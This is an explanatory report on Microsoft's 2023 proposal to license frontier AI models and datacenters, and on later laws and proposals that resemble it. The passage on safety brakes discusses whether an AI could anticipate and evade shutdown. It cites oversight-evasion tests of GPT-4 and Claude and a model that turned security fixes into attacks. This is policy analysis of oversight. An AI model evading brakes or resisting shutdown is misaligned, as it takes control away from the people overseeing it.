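# Microsoft's 2023 proposal to regulate AI at each layer of the technology stack

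## What did Microsoft propose, and why should law follow the technology stack?

Microsoft's 2023 policy paper *Governing AI* proposed separate legal duties for the makers of AI products, the developers of powerful AI models and the operators of AI datacenters. Product makers would answer to the laws that already govern their business. Developers of the most advanced models, and operators of the datacenters used to train and run them, would need a license from a new government agency, which could refuse or withdraw it.

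Microsoft released the paper, subtitled *A Blueprint for the Future*, on May 25, 2023, with a foreword by its president, Brad Smith. OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested, had released GPT-4 that March, and governments were considering how to respond. On May 4, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. They discussed openness with policymakers, the testing of AI systems and protection against attackers, according to the White House (2023). On May 16, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license, as Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported. Microsoft endorsed that call nine days later. The mood had changed by May 2025, when Altman testified again and, according to Fortune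 (2025), wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

The blueprint has five points:

1. Governments should build on existing safety frameworks, starting with the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had completed four months earlier.
2. The law should require safety brakes, a means for people to shut a system down, in AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid.
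3. The law should place different duties on different firms according to the part of the technology that each one manages.
4. Companies should disclose more about their AI systems, and academics and nonprofits should get more access to AI resources.
5. Governments and companies should work together to use AI against the social problems that come with it.

This report covers the third point. In *Governing AI*, the speech that launched the paper in Washington, Smith called this point "the most substantive part" of what the company was publishing.

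### Five technical layers, three regulated ones

A technology stack is the software and hardware layers that a product depends on, each running on the one below. Microsoft divided the AI stack into five layers and illustrated them with the example of GPT-4.

The datacenter is the bottom layer. OpenAI's engineers worked in San Francisco, but they trained GPT-4 in a datacenter west of Des Moines, Iowa, on a supercomputer Microsoft had built for OpenAI's exclusive use. It had more than 285,000 processor cores and more than 10,000 advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. The next layer is acceleration software, which speeds up the training and running of large models. The pretrained model is in the middle. Other firms' programs reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Microsoft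 sold access to GPT-4 this way through its cloud service, Azure. Applications are the top layer. Running a finished model takes less specialized machinery than training one, so deployment can spread across datacenters in several countries.

Only three of the five layers carry a duty in Microsoft's plan.

| Layer | Example | Proposed duty |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | ChatGPT, Bing Chat, GitHub Copilot | Comply with existing and evolving law |
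| API services | Azure OpenAI Service | None of its own |
| Pretrained models | GPT-4 | For powerful models: meet safety and security requirements before release, then obtain a license to deploy |
| Acceleration software | No product named | None of its own |
| Datacenters | The Iowa supercomputer | Obtain a license based on security, export-control compliance and safety protocols |

Microsoft's reason for choosing these three layers was loose. It said that law could "probably" do the most good there. It gave fuller reasons for each layer individually.

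The same model can draft a speech or help decide who gets a home loan, and the danger to people differs greatly between the two uses. Microsoft argued that in many cases no one can identify or test for these effects until a specific application exists. Laws also already cover loans, drugs and aircraft. Duties concerning effects on people therefore belong with the firm that puts the model to use.

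That argument doesn't cover dangers that don't depend on any one product. Microsoft reported that larger models had shown abilities that nobody had predicted or could have observed at a smaller scale, and that it had sometimes learned the extent of a model's abilities only through controlled releases to users. It also expected some people to use AI as a weapon. A banking regulator has no reason to examine a model before a bank adopts it. Microsoft wanted a regulator that would examine the models themselves, but only the few at the frontier, which it called highly capable models.

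Microsoft proposed regulating datacenters as a way to enforce the rules for AI models. An agency cannot inspect a model it doesn't know exists, but a frontier model needs so much computing power, and such specialized chips and engineering, that Microsoft saw the datacenter as an "effective control point". The argument depends on there being few such datacenters, because licensing is a workable check on a few dozen operators but a poor one on many thousands. The blueprint doesn't include a count.

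Not everyone in the industry went past the first step. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, wanted rules at "the point at which technology meets society", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. She opposed a new agency and conceded only that some AI tools might need a license. IBM's position was close to Microsoft's proposal for the application layer, without the rules for the two layers below it. The companies disagreed about whether a model can be dangerous enough to regulate before anyone has applied it to anything.

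### Existing law for applications

Microsoft wanted little new law for applications. Its main example was mortgage lending. US law forbids a bank to discriminate by race or gender when it chooses borrowers, whether a loan officer or software makes the choice. Smith told the launch audience that he could not imagine a lawyer doing well in court by arguing that a machine had made the bank discriminate.

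Because the duty falls on the user of the tool, the user must also do much of the work of meeting it. A bank would have to find out how its tool treats applicants from different groups, and a court or agency would have to be able to check the bank's findings. Microsoft promised to share its methods with customers and to support training for legislators, judges and lawyers, as it had done when personal computers began to appear in court cases. It also wanted AI specialists in nearly every government agency. The Food and Drug Administration would need them to evaluate the use of AI in clinical trials, and the Federal Aviation Administration would need them to evaluate its use in aircraft design.

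Agencies lack more than expertise. At the Senate hearing, Christopher Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, objected that existing regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they would need. Montgomery agreed, although she was arguing for reliance on those regulators. Microsoft's request for funding, staff and skills would address the shortage of resources but not the lack of legal powers. This may matter little in lending, where the prohibition is old and clear. In other areas there may be no statute to apply, and Microsoft claimed only that new laws were unnecessary "in many areas."

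### Do duties belong where the layers are?

Internet lawyers had already argued about a similar idea. According to *Protocol Layering and Internet Policy* (2013), some scholars and companies wanted to make layers a central organizing principle of internet regulation. Microsoft credited its scheme to its own recent thinking about AI, so the earlier debate is only a parallel, but it offers a way to test the premise that law should follow the technology stack.

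Solum and Chung (2004), in *The Layers Principle*, divided the internet into six layers and numbered them from the top: content, applications, transport, internet protocol, link and physical. Law, they argued, should respect the separation between them. One corollary rules out any regulation that would make a layer handle data differently because of information available only at another layer. The other tells regulators to minimize the distance between the layer where they want an effect and the layer they regulate. If O is a layer's number, the distance between layers x and y is

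D(x, y) = |O(x) − O(y)|

Suppose a government cuts its country's physical links to the global internet to keep out pornography. It is regulating the physical links, at layer 6, to control content, at layer 1, five layers away. The cut also blocks baseball scores and scholarly papers, while determined users still get through by telephone or satellite. Solum and Chung argued that any rule that crosses layers tends to restrict innocent uses and miss some of the harm.

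With Microsoft's five layers numbered in the same way, two of its duties have a distance of zero. Lending law acts on applications to prevent harm from applications, and a model license acts on models to prevent dangers that arise in models. The datacenter license crosses two layers when its purpose is to catch unlicensed models, and four when it requires a datacenter operator to be able to stop an AI system that runs a power grid. Microsoft defended its scheme as faithful to the architecture of the technology, but by this measure the datacenter license is the kind of rule that a regulator following that architecture should avoid.

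The datacenter license can still be justified. Solum and Chung intended a strong presumption against crossing layers, which a compelling reason can overcome if no rule that crosses fewer layers would work without too great a burden. Microsoft has a plausible reason, because a developer who never applies for a license is hard to find at the model layer but still has to train the model somewhere. The analogy to the internet is also loose. The internet's lower layers carry data without regard to its contents, which allowed Tim Berners-Lee to build the World Wide Web cheaply. A datacenter operator knows at least which customer has rented thousands of chips and for how long, so a rule can apply to only the largest jobs. Some of the operator's duties, such as guarding the building against intruders, concern the infrastructure layer itself, so they don't cross layers.

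The risk that licensing would miss some of the harm is harder to dismiss. A license binds only datacenters within the licensing government's reach, and Microsoft itself called it "trivial" to move a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, from one country to another.

AI's layers are also less clearly defined than the internet's. Engineers built the separation between internet layers into the network's protocols. Microsoft conceded that there is "no single right way" to describe an AI stack and that any two developers would probably describe it differently. A statute based on one description could fit badly once products change, and firms would have a reason to arrange their products to shift the duty to someone else.

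### When several firms make one system

A month before the blueprint, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) first circulated *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, which argued that a layer of technology often does not correspond to a defendant a court could hold liable. Several firms jointly produce what an AI system does, each controls only its own part, and typically none controls the whole. Each can usually see only a step or two along the chain, a limit the paper calls its "accountability horizon". The developer does not know every way customers will use a model, and the customers do not know how the developer trained and tested it, so in many cases nobody has all the knowledge needed to assess risk soundly.

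The bank in Microsoft's example might buy its lending tool from a software firm that built the tool on another company's model. If the tool turns down too many applicants of one race, the bank can discover this by comparing approval rates. But it may not be able to tell whether the fault lies in its own data, the software firm's design or the training of the model. The bank can fix only its own data, so its one sure remedy is to stop using the tool.

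Cobbe and colleagues found a legal version of this problem in a draft of the European Union's AI Act. A customer who used an AI service for a purpose the provider had not intended could become responsible for the underlying system, including training and testing duties that only the developer could perform, while the developer would have no obligations. The problem also arises when a firm modifies a model. If the bank retrains the model on its own loan records, it works at both the application layer and the model layer. The original developer no longer controls the result, and the bank did not see how the original model was made.

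Microsoft's blueprint acknowledges that responsibilities are "often shared or even distributed". A month later, Smith (2023) argued in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* that those closest to decisions on design, deployment and use are best placed to carry the corresponding duties, though he added that this is "not always easy". His test is better than the diagram because it attaches duties to what a firm does. A bank that retrained a model and used it in lending would owe a developer's duties for the retraining and a lender's duties for the loans.

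But the test does not give the bank the information it needs. The obvious place for a duty to supply that information is the API, where the model passes from one firm to another, but the API is one of the two layers for which Microsoft proposed no duty. The model license would not help most lenders either, because it would cover only the most advanced models. The developer of an ordinary credit-scoring model would owe the bank nothing new. Microsoft promised to help its own customers, but other suppliers were free not to do the same. At the Senate hearing, Altman had said that toolmakers, the firms that build on their tools and the final users all bear some responsibility, but that he did not yet know how the law should divide it.

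*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the outcome "accountability fragmentation" and favors dividing responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. To apply this standard, a regulator would first need to know which firms supply which others, but *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that researchers had still done relatively little to document those relationships.

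## How would the licenses for models and datacenters work?

Microsoft proposed one license for developers to release highly capable models and another for datacenter operators. A developer's license would be valid only inside a datacenter whose operator was licensed.

### Which models would need a license?

Microsoft wanted only a few models to require licenses. It suggested that governments first identify them with a threshold for training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, and then move "in short order" to a threshold based on measured capabilities. It did not propose a compute figure or list any capability tests.

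A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, which makes it a convenient trigger for a legal duty. But Microsoft called it an imperfect proxy for capability and didn't expect it to last. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer calculations, and a new model architecture could change the relationship between compute and capability. If the law sets a compute threshold and researchers then find a way to reach the same capability with a tenth of the calculations, a developer could train a model as capable as the ones lawmakers were worried about without needing a license.

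A capability threshold would apply regardless of how the developer had trained the model. Microsoft wanted it to cover high ability in areas that matter to safety and security, and breakthroughs that people ought to understand before going further. Someone would have to turn these criteria into tests. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that it is sometimes not technically feasible to put a term like "dangerous capabilities" into practice. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), who studied whether the drug approval system could work for frontier AI, listed the difficulty of defining the regulated product among the reasons for a poor fit.

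Capability tests also come late, since they can't be run until a model exists, and Microsoft had discovered some abilities only after release. An agency could use such tests to decide whether to allow a release, but a developer couldn't use them to decide whether to report a training run in advance. A government that wanted early notice would probably have to keep a compute threshold for that purpose.

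### What would a developer have to do?

Microsoft's conditions for a model license follow the life of the model, roughly in this order:

1. The developer notifies the agency before a large training run.
2. It assesses the risks, looking for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities, and passes several checkpoints during development.
3. Its own staff and outside experts test the model extensively before release.
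4. It limits deployment according to the remaining risk and how well users, regulators and others can manage that risk.
5. It monitors the model after release to check that the guardrails work and that people remain in control.

The developer would also have to tell the agency promptly about anything that affected safety or security. Microsoft didn't say what test result should lead the agency to refuse a license.

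The blueprint refers to a license "to develop or deploy" a model. At a hearing on September 12, 2023, Senator Jon Ossoff asked Brad Smith whether the license would be for developing or deploying (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2025). Smith answered that it should mostly be a license to deploy, with a duty to tell the agency when some training runs begin and end. He compared the model to a new Boeing aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies before an airline can fly it. Under this approach, OpenAI would need a license to offer a new GPT model, but Microsoft wouldn't need another to put that model into Office.

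Smith told the senators that the new agency should not try to handle everything, and that the Food and Drug Administration should keep approving drugs. This partly addresses Stanford HAI's concern that an AI "super-regulator" would duplicate or contradict existing agencies. The new agency would still overlap with others wherever a licensed model ran something they already regulate, such as a power grid.

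US constitutional law would also limit the agency. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs, but it doesn't rule out regulation. The paper found a bigger obstacle in procedural due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes something away. The government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. This matters more if licensing comes after training, because the agency could refuse to license a model the developer has already paid to train.

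### What would a datacenter operator have to do?

To get a license, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", which includes the means to intervene in AI systems that control critical infrastructure. Compliance with export controls is a possible condition in Microsoft's text but a definite one in its diagram.

The operator would also have to exchange information about attackers with model developers and the regulator, check the identity of customers in sensitive cases, and help to enforce export controls for as long as it held the license. Microsoft also suggested, as "one possible approach", that operators report any use of computing power that looks like a large training run, so that the regulator could investigate.

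The reporting duty would connect the two licenses. An operator can estimate the size of a customer's job without reading the customer's data:

training compute ≈ number of chips × calculations per chip per second × seconds × share of capacity in use

The operator knows how many chips the customer has rented, of what kind and for how long. By assuming the chips were fully used, it can calculate an upper limit on the computation the customer could have done. If that limit exceeds the threshold, the regulator can check whether the customer gave notice of the training run. A customer could try to avoid this by splitting the work among several operators, so the regulator would need to combine their reports.

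Companies other than the large cloud providers could also get datacenter licenses. Microsoft wanted developers to be able to choose among several licensed suppliers, and to be free to build their own datacenters if they met the same standards.

### Who has to know what under KY3C?

The Know Your Customer rule requires banks to verify who their customers are, judge how risky each one is and watch transactions for suspicious activity. KY3C, Microsoft's extension of the rule to AI, would also require knowing the cloud and the content. *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), written testimony for the September hearing, assigned the duties more precisely than the blueprint had.

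| Part | Who bears the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Know your cloud | Developers of highly capable models | Use only licensed datacenters |
| Know your customer | Datacenter operators; in some cases model developers or operators of highly sensitive applications | Know who is using the model, at least in high-risk or sensitive cases |
| Know your content | Firms that deploy AI systems | Label AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video where the risk of harm is significant |

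The content rule protects the public and has little to do with licensing. A firm could comply by attaching a signed record of origin to a file or by embedding a watermark in the file. Smith was less sure about text. He told the senators that nobody expects a speaker to announce which paragraphs their staff wrote.

The rule on knowing the customer is the least settled. The blueprint's foreword assigns this duty to whichever company deals directly with the customer, but the document later assigns it to the cloud operator. Suppose a startup builds a chemistry assistant on GPT-4 and runs it through Microsoft's cloud. The startup knows its users, while Microsoft may know only the startup. If the duty falls on Microsoft, either the startup has to hand over its users' details or Microsoft has to accept knowing only the startup. Microsoft acknowledged that someone would have to work out who collects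 and keeps the data.

### How would a safety brake work in a city water system?

Smith gave the water supply as one example of a system that should have a safety brake. Microsoft suggested that regulators begin with AI that affects a large network, handles physical inputs or outputs, works at least partly on its own and could cause large-scale harm if it failed. A highly capable model that runs a city utility's pumps would meet all four criteria, but a chatbot that answers the utility's billing questions would not, and would need no brake.

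At the application layer, the firm that builds the control system would have to include a brake that can detect unintended behavior and disengage the AI. The brake might monitor the pressure in the water mains and return the pumps to human control if the pressure left a safe range. The utility would have to test the brake regularly and prove that its staff could use it.

At the model layer, the developer would need a license that permitted this use and would have to keep monitoring the model. Microsoft also wanted a review of the model in its particular setting, in this case running pumps.

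At the infrastructure layer, the system could run only in a licensed datacenter, whose operator would have a separate way to stop it. Suppose a faulty sensor reports low pressure, and the AI drives the pumps so hard that pipes start to burst. The utility's staff try to disengage the AI, but their control depends on the same failed software. They call the datacenter operator, who shuts down the AI or blocks its commands from leaving the building. Microsoft's proposal required the operator to be able to intervene but didn't specify how, though these are the obvious methods.

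The example also shows gaps in the proposal. The datacenter operator can see computing activity but not water pressure, so it depends on someone else to raise the alarm. Microsoft expected "close and regular coordination" between the utility, the operator and regulators, but did not describe an alarm system. An elevator is safe once its brake stops it, but a city will run short of water if its pumps stop, so the utility also needs a way to run them without the AI. Microsoft would also let a utility qualify for a license to run its own datacenter, in which case the utility would control both brakes.

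William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, described a stricter arrangement at the hearing. For critical uses, he wanted a person between the model's output and anything that could cause grievous harm. Under his rule, someone at the utility would have to approve a dangerous command before it reached the pumps, whereas Microsoft's brake lets the AI act and relies on people to stop it in time.

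Microsoft considered the objection that an AI more capable than people might foresee their reactions and get around the brake. It answered in 2023 that existing models couldn't do this. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down, and concluded that neither was capable enough. Microsoft added that such testing had to continue.

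That answer is out of date because it was about two early models. Evaluators in 2026 report that models are far better at attacking software. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that one open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. This didn't test whether a model could resist shutdown, but most brakes would be software too. Pitchers, in *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind*, reported that Smith had told Euronews that brakes "at multiple layers" would keep AI under control. Several brakes are better than one only if the same attack can't defeat them all, which favors simple physical measures such as cutting the power or the network connection.

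### Would the datacenter license cover training?

Microsoft's diagram and text differ on which uses of a datacenter would require a license. The diagram shows a datacenter license "for training and deployment of powerful AI models". The text proposes licenses for datacenters used for "the testing or deployment of these models", although a nearby passage refers to the datacenters where developers build them. Microsoft repeated the mismatch in a later edition of the blueprint for Japan.

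The difference matters because training produces the model's weights, which a thief would want to steal. If the license covers only testing and deployment, a developer could train a model in a building with no security requirements and no duty to report large jobs. The regulator would first learn of the model when the developer asked to release it, and might never learn of it if the developer didn't ask.

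Open-weight models are a harder problem because anyone can download and run them. Microsoft wanted highly capable models to run only in licensed datacenters, but a developer who publishes the weights can't control where people run them. The agency couldn't make the developer monitor every copy, and withdrawing the license wouldn't remove copies already downloaded. The agency would have to either forbid the release of weights above the threshold or exempt open-weight models from the datacenter rule. The blueprint proposes neither and doesn't explain how else to confine these models. It mentions open-source models only once, in a passage about computing power for academics.

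In September, Smith told Congress that the effect on open-source models needed deep consideration. He imagined an academic who builds a small open model that does only four things well, one of which could help create a dangerous virus. He called this a "conundrum" and said Microsoft was trying to build safety controls into its datacenters for open-source models that ran there. Those controls would not affect a copy on someone's own computer.

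Ossoff pressed the same point, asking how anyone could know what people load onto an offline device. Dally replied that even very large models would fit on a big USB drive, and that governments could effectively regulate only use and deployment. But use is the hardest part to see with an open-weight model. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned that trying to track the whole chain would require unprecedented surveillance and still fail.

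### Could a government enforce the licenses?

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing could not work. Malicious developers would ignore the law, so the government would have to watch datacenters for large training runs. But the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling, so more people can afford it, and the government would have to watch for ever smaller runs in more countries.

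Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, a rate of tenfold in a little over four years. Their other example was Falcon, then among the best open-source language models, which was trained on 384 GPUs for 60 days, or 552,960 GPU-hours. At the cloud prices Kapoor and Narayanan quoted, $1.44 to $4.10 per GPU-hour, training would cost between about $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They put it below $1 million, since bulk buyers usually pay less.

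They also doubted that licensing would make AI safer, even if a government could enforce it. With fewer models to choose from, thousands of applications would depend on the same one and share its security flaws. They wanted a wide range of companies, academics and nonprofits to build and examine advanced models instead.

They conceded that licensing only the most powerful models, those above a compute threshold, was "perhaps" more feasible. But they thought it would need either voluntary compliance from every capable developer or extraordinary government powers, and would gain a few years at most.

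Microsoft's proposal was of this narrower kind. The best reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that the most expensive training runs remain concentrated in a few companies. Smith told the senators that models like GPT-4 were relatively easy to regulate because there would be only "1, or 2, or 10" of them. Later spending supports this indirectly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. That figure also includes the hardware for running finished models, but it suggests that keeping up with the frontier has become more expensive, even if last year's abilities have become cheaper.

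Both sides can therefore be right about costs. They disagree about whether a model is dangerous because it is at the frontier or because it reaches some fixed level of ability. If the main worry is the unknown abilities of each new generation, the threshold can rise with the frontier, and the agency will always have only a few developers to supervise. If the worry is a particular ability, such as helping to design a virus, the threshold has to stay fixed while the number of developers who can cross it grows. When Ossoff asked Smith which kind of threshold he wanted, Smith called it a critical question that people were still working to answer.

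Recent measurements show that abilities spread beyond the leading companies within months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its overall capability index, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. The UK's AI Safety Institute put it at four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The article also noted that users can remove an open model's guardrails.

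If licenses applied only to the closed models of a few companies, the public could get models with similar abilities without any license in less than a year. That is much shorter than the few years Kapoor and Narayanan conceded. But these gaps arose without a licensing system, and open-weight developers need datacenters too. A license that covered training could slow them down if it applied in the countries where they train. Dally doubted that a national rule could achieve this. If people couldn't create models in the United States, he told the senators, "they'll create them somewhere else."

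## Which later laws and proposals resemble it?

The closest match to Microsoft's plan appeared less than four months later. On September 8, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for AI legislation, as Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported. It was a short outline, not a bill, and its first item was licensing by an independent oversight body. Laws passed since then mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing, but not to ask permission.

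### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The senators wanted to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and developers of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), as recorded in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, would require licensed developers to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. It would also allow the oversight body to audit applicants.

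This was broader than Microsoft's model license, which would have covered a facial recognition model only if it was also one of the few most capable models. But the framework had no datacenter license. For hardware, it called only for limits on exports to China, Russia and other adversaries. It also proposed that people harmed by AI should be able to sue the companies responsible.

Both plans call for "safety brakes", but they use the term differently. Microsoft meant a way to shut a system down, such as one that runs the pumps in a city water system. The senators' examples were telling people when AI makes a decision about them and giving them a right to human review, neither of which would shut a system down. A bank could comply by telling a rejected borrower that software had made the decision and having an employee review the application.

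Smith endorsed the framework at the Senate hearing on September 12. In his written testimony, he said Microsoft supported its licensing regime and asked Congress to add licensed datacenters. He wanted the regime to provide a basis for agreements with like-minded countries to accept each other's safety evaluations, much as common aviation standards let an aircraft fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. Separately from licensing, he suggested that Congress could require federal contractors to attest that they followed standards based on the government's AI Risk Management Framework, starting with systems that affect people's rights or access to services.

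It isn't clear how much the senators took from Microsoft. Blumenthal told the hearing that his conversations with industry leaders "like Mr. Smith" had encouraged him, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. However, he didn't credit Microsoft with any part of the framework.

Licensing had other supporters. Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, called for a licensing regime at a congressional hearing on April 19, five weeks before Microsoft's paper (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023). In June, the executive director of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, told a House committee that the country might need a new body to license AI software. The phrase "safety brakes" may be borrowed from Microsoft, but it is weak evidence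 of influence because its meaning is different.

Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023. Two years later, he and Hawley introduced a milder bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations unless the developer took part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. The developer would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

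This resembles a license, except that the bill gives the department no power to refuse one, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in the tests. The department would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules to Congress, including licensing requirements and ways to monitor cloud computing. Changing the compute threshold would require a new act of Congress, which would make it hard to move quickly to a threshold based on capabilities, as Microsoft advised.

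### Do the rules for models require permission?

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, is the academic proposal closest to Microsoft's model license. It cites Microsoft's blueprint only in a footnote, alongside Matheny's testimony and Altman's Senate hearing, so the blueprint appears to have been one precedent among several. Its 24 authors include Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and several people from OpenAI, though according to the paper, authorship doesn't imply endorsement by the individuals or their employers.

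The paper went further than Microsoft on when a license should apply. Smith had used his aircraft comparison to ask mainly for a license to deploy. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that experimental aircraft also need a special certificate for test flights. They argued that a deployment license alone might be inadequate, because someone could steal a model before its release and a company might use a powerful model internally without releasing it. A development license could require security measures and a risk assessment before training began.

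Anderljung and colleagues also outlined which test results should block a model's release, a question Microsoft had left open. In their view, a model that could help design vaccines but also predict how a pathogen could escape immunity might be released with strong safeguards, while one that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should not be released. They conceded that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a regulation and thought licensing could place an excessive burden on the models of 2023.

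**The 2023 executive order.** President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110*, signed on October 30, 2023, required disclosure. Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, how they protected its weights and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The cluster threshold was 10^20 calculations per second, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024).

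The two thresholds fit together. A cluster at the reporting limit, running at full capacity, would reach the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

Real training uses only part of a cluster's capacity, and a developer can wait longer than 12 days. A cluster half that size, running at 40 percent of capacity, would take about 58 days. Its owner would not have to report it, but the developer would still have to report the model. Heim and colleagues made the general point that the limit would miss some clusters that could train frontier models.

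The order gave the government information but no power to approve or refuse a release. It was also easy to undo. President Donald Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The European Union's AI Act also lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and give information to firms that build on their models. This last duty partly fills the gap that Microsoft's plan left at the API. A firm that builds a lending tool on a general-purpose model can now expect the developer to explain the model's abilities and limits. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

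The Act presumes that a model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These conditions are close to the ones Microsoft wanted to attach to a license, but the developer doesn't have to wait for approval before releasing the model. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model after release.

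The EU AI Act's rules for AI in critical infrastructure are close to Microsoft's proposed safety brake. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and the list of high-risk systems includes safety components in water and electricity supply. The European Commission included the stop button in its first draft in April 2021, two years before Microsoft's paper, so the requirement can't have come from that paper.

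California, New York and Illinois have also chosen disclosure over licensing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

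Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to require one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can tell the public that a company isn't following its own safety framework, while under a disclosure law outsiders have to find this out themselves. But a developer doesn't need an audit to release a model, and may release several between audits.

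The state laws share Microsoft's focus on a few powerful developers, but that is weak evidence that Microsoft influenced them. California's law drew on a report by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had convened after vetoing an earlier bill. A revenue test also exempts a small company even if its model is highly capable, whereas Microsoft wanted the license to depend on the model.

### Who checks the datacenters and their customers?

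Microsoft's influence is easiest to document in research on cloud computing. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies verify any customer whose computing use passed a high threshold. They wrote that Microsoft and AI researchers had already proposed the concept, and cited the blueprint.

Egan and Heim addressed a gap in export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and American providers had no duty to check their customers' identities. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals. A seller can't take back an exported chip, but a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time. Under their scheme, the cloud company would identify a customer's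 owners and directors, ask what the computing was for and report high-risk cases to the government.

Egan and Heim drew some warnings from banking, the model for Microsoft's own customer rule. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Customers then began to split large deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022. But they thought the burden of a cloud scheme was likely to be low, because it would affect only a few providers and a small number of their customers.

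AI developers could split their work too, but Heim and colleagues argued that a well-placed threshold would make this difficult. Suppose the threshold is just above what today's best models need, and the next generation needs ten times as much. A developer would have to spread one training run across about ten providers to keep each share below the threshold. Few companies can supply computing on that scale, and coordinating the work would slow the training. The argument weakens if better algorithms let developers make the next advance with much less computing.

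Heim and colleagues proposed four jobs for cloud companies: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers report and cutting off those who break the rules. They found that a provider could probably distinguish a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model with data it already collects, such as billing records and network traffic. But it couldn't confirm which data a customer had trained on without seeing the customer's code and files. They cited Smith in suggesting that customer checks be extended to American developers, and they thought licensing cloud companies might have a role.

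Heim and colleagues also warned that when a cloud company owns an AI developer or has a close partnership with one, both profit from fast progress and have a reason to report falsely. They named Microsoft and OpenAI as an example of such ties, and called for outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and possibly antitrust measures.

**The federal customer rule.** In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security described this as collecting "Know Your Customer" information. The companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. Crowell's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) traces the rule partly to an executive order of January 2021, more than two years before Microsoft's blueprint, and partly to Biden's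 2023 order.

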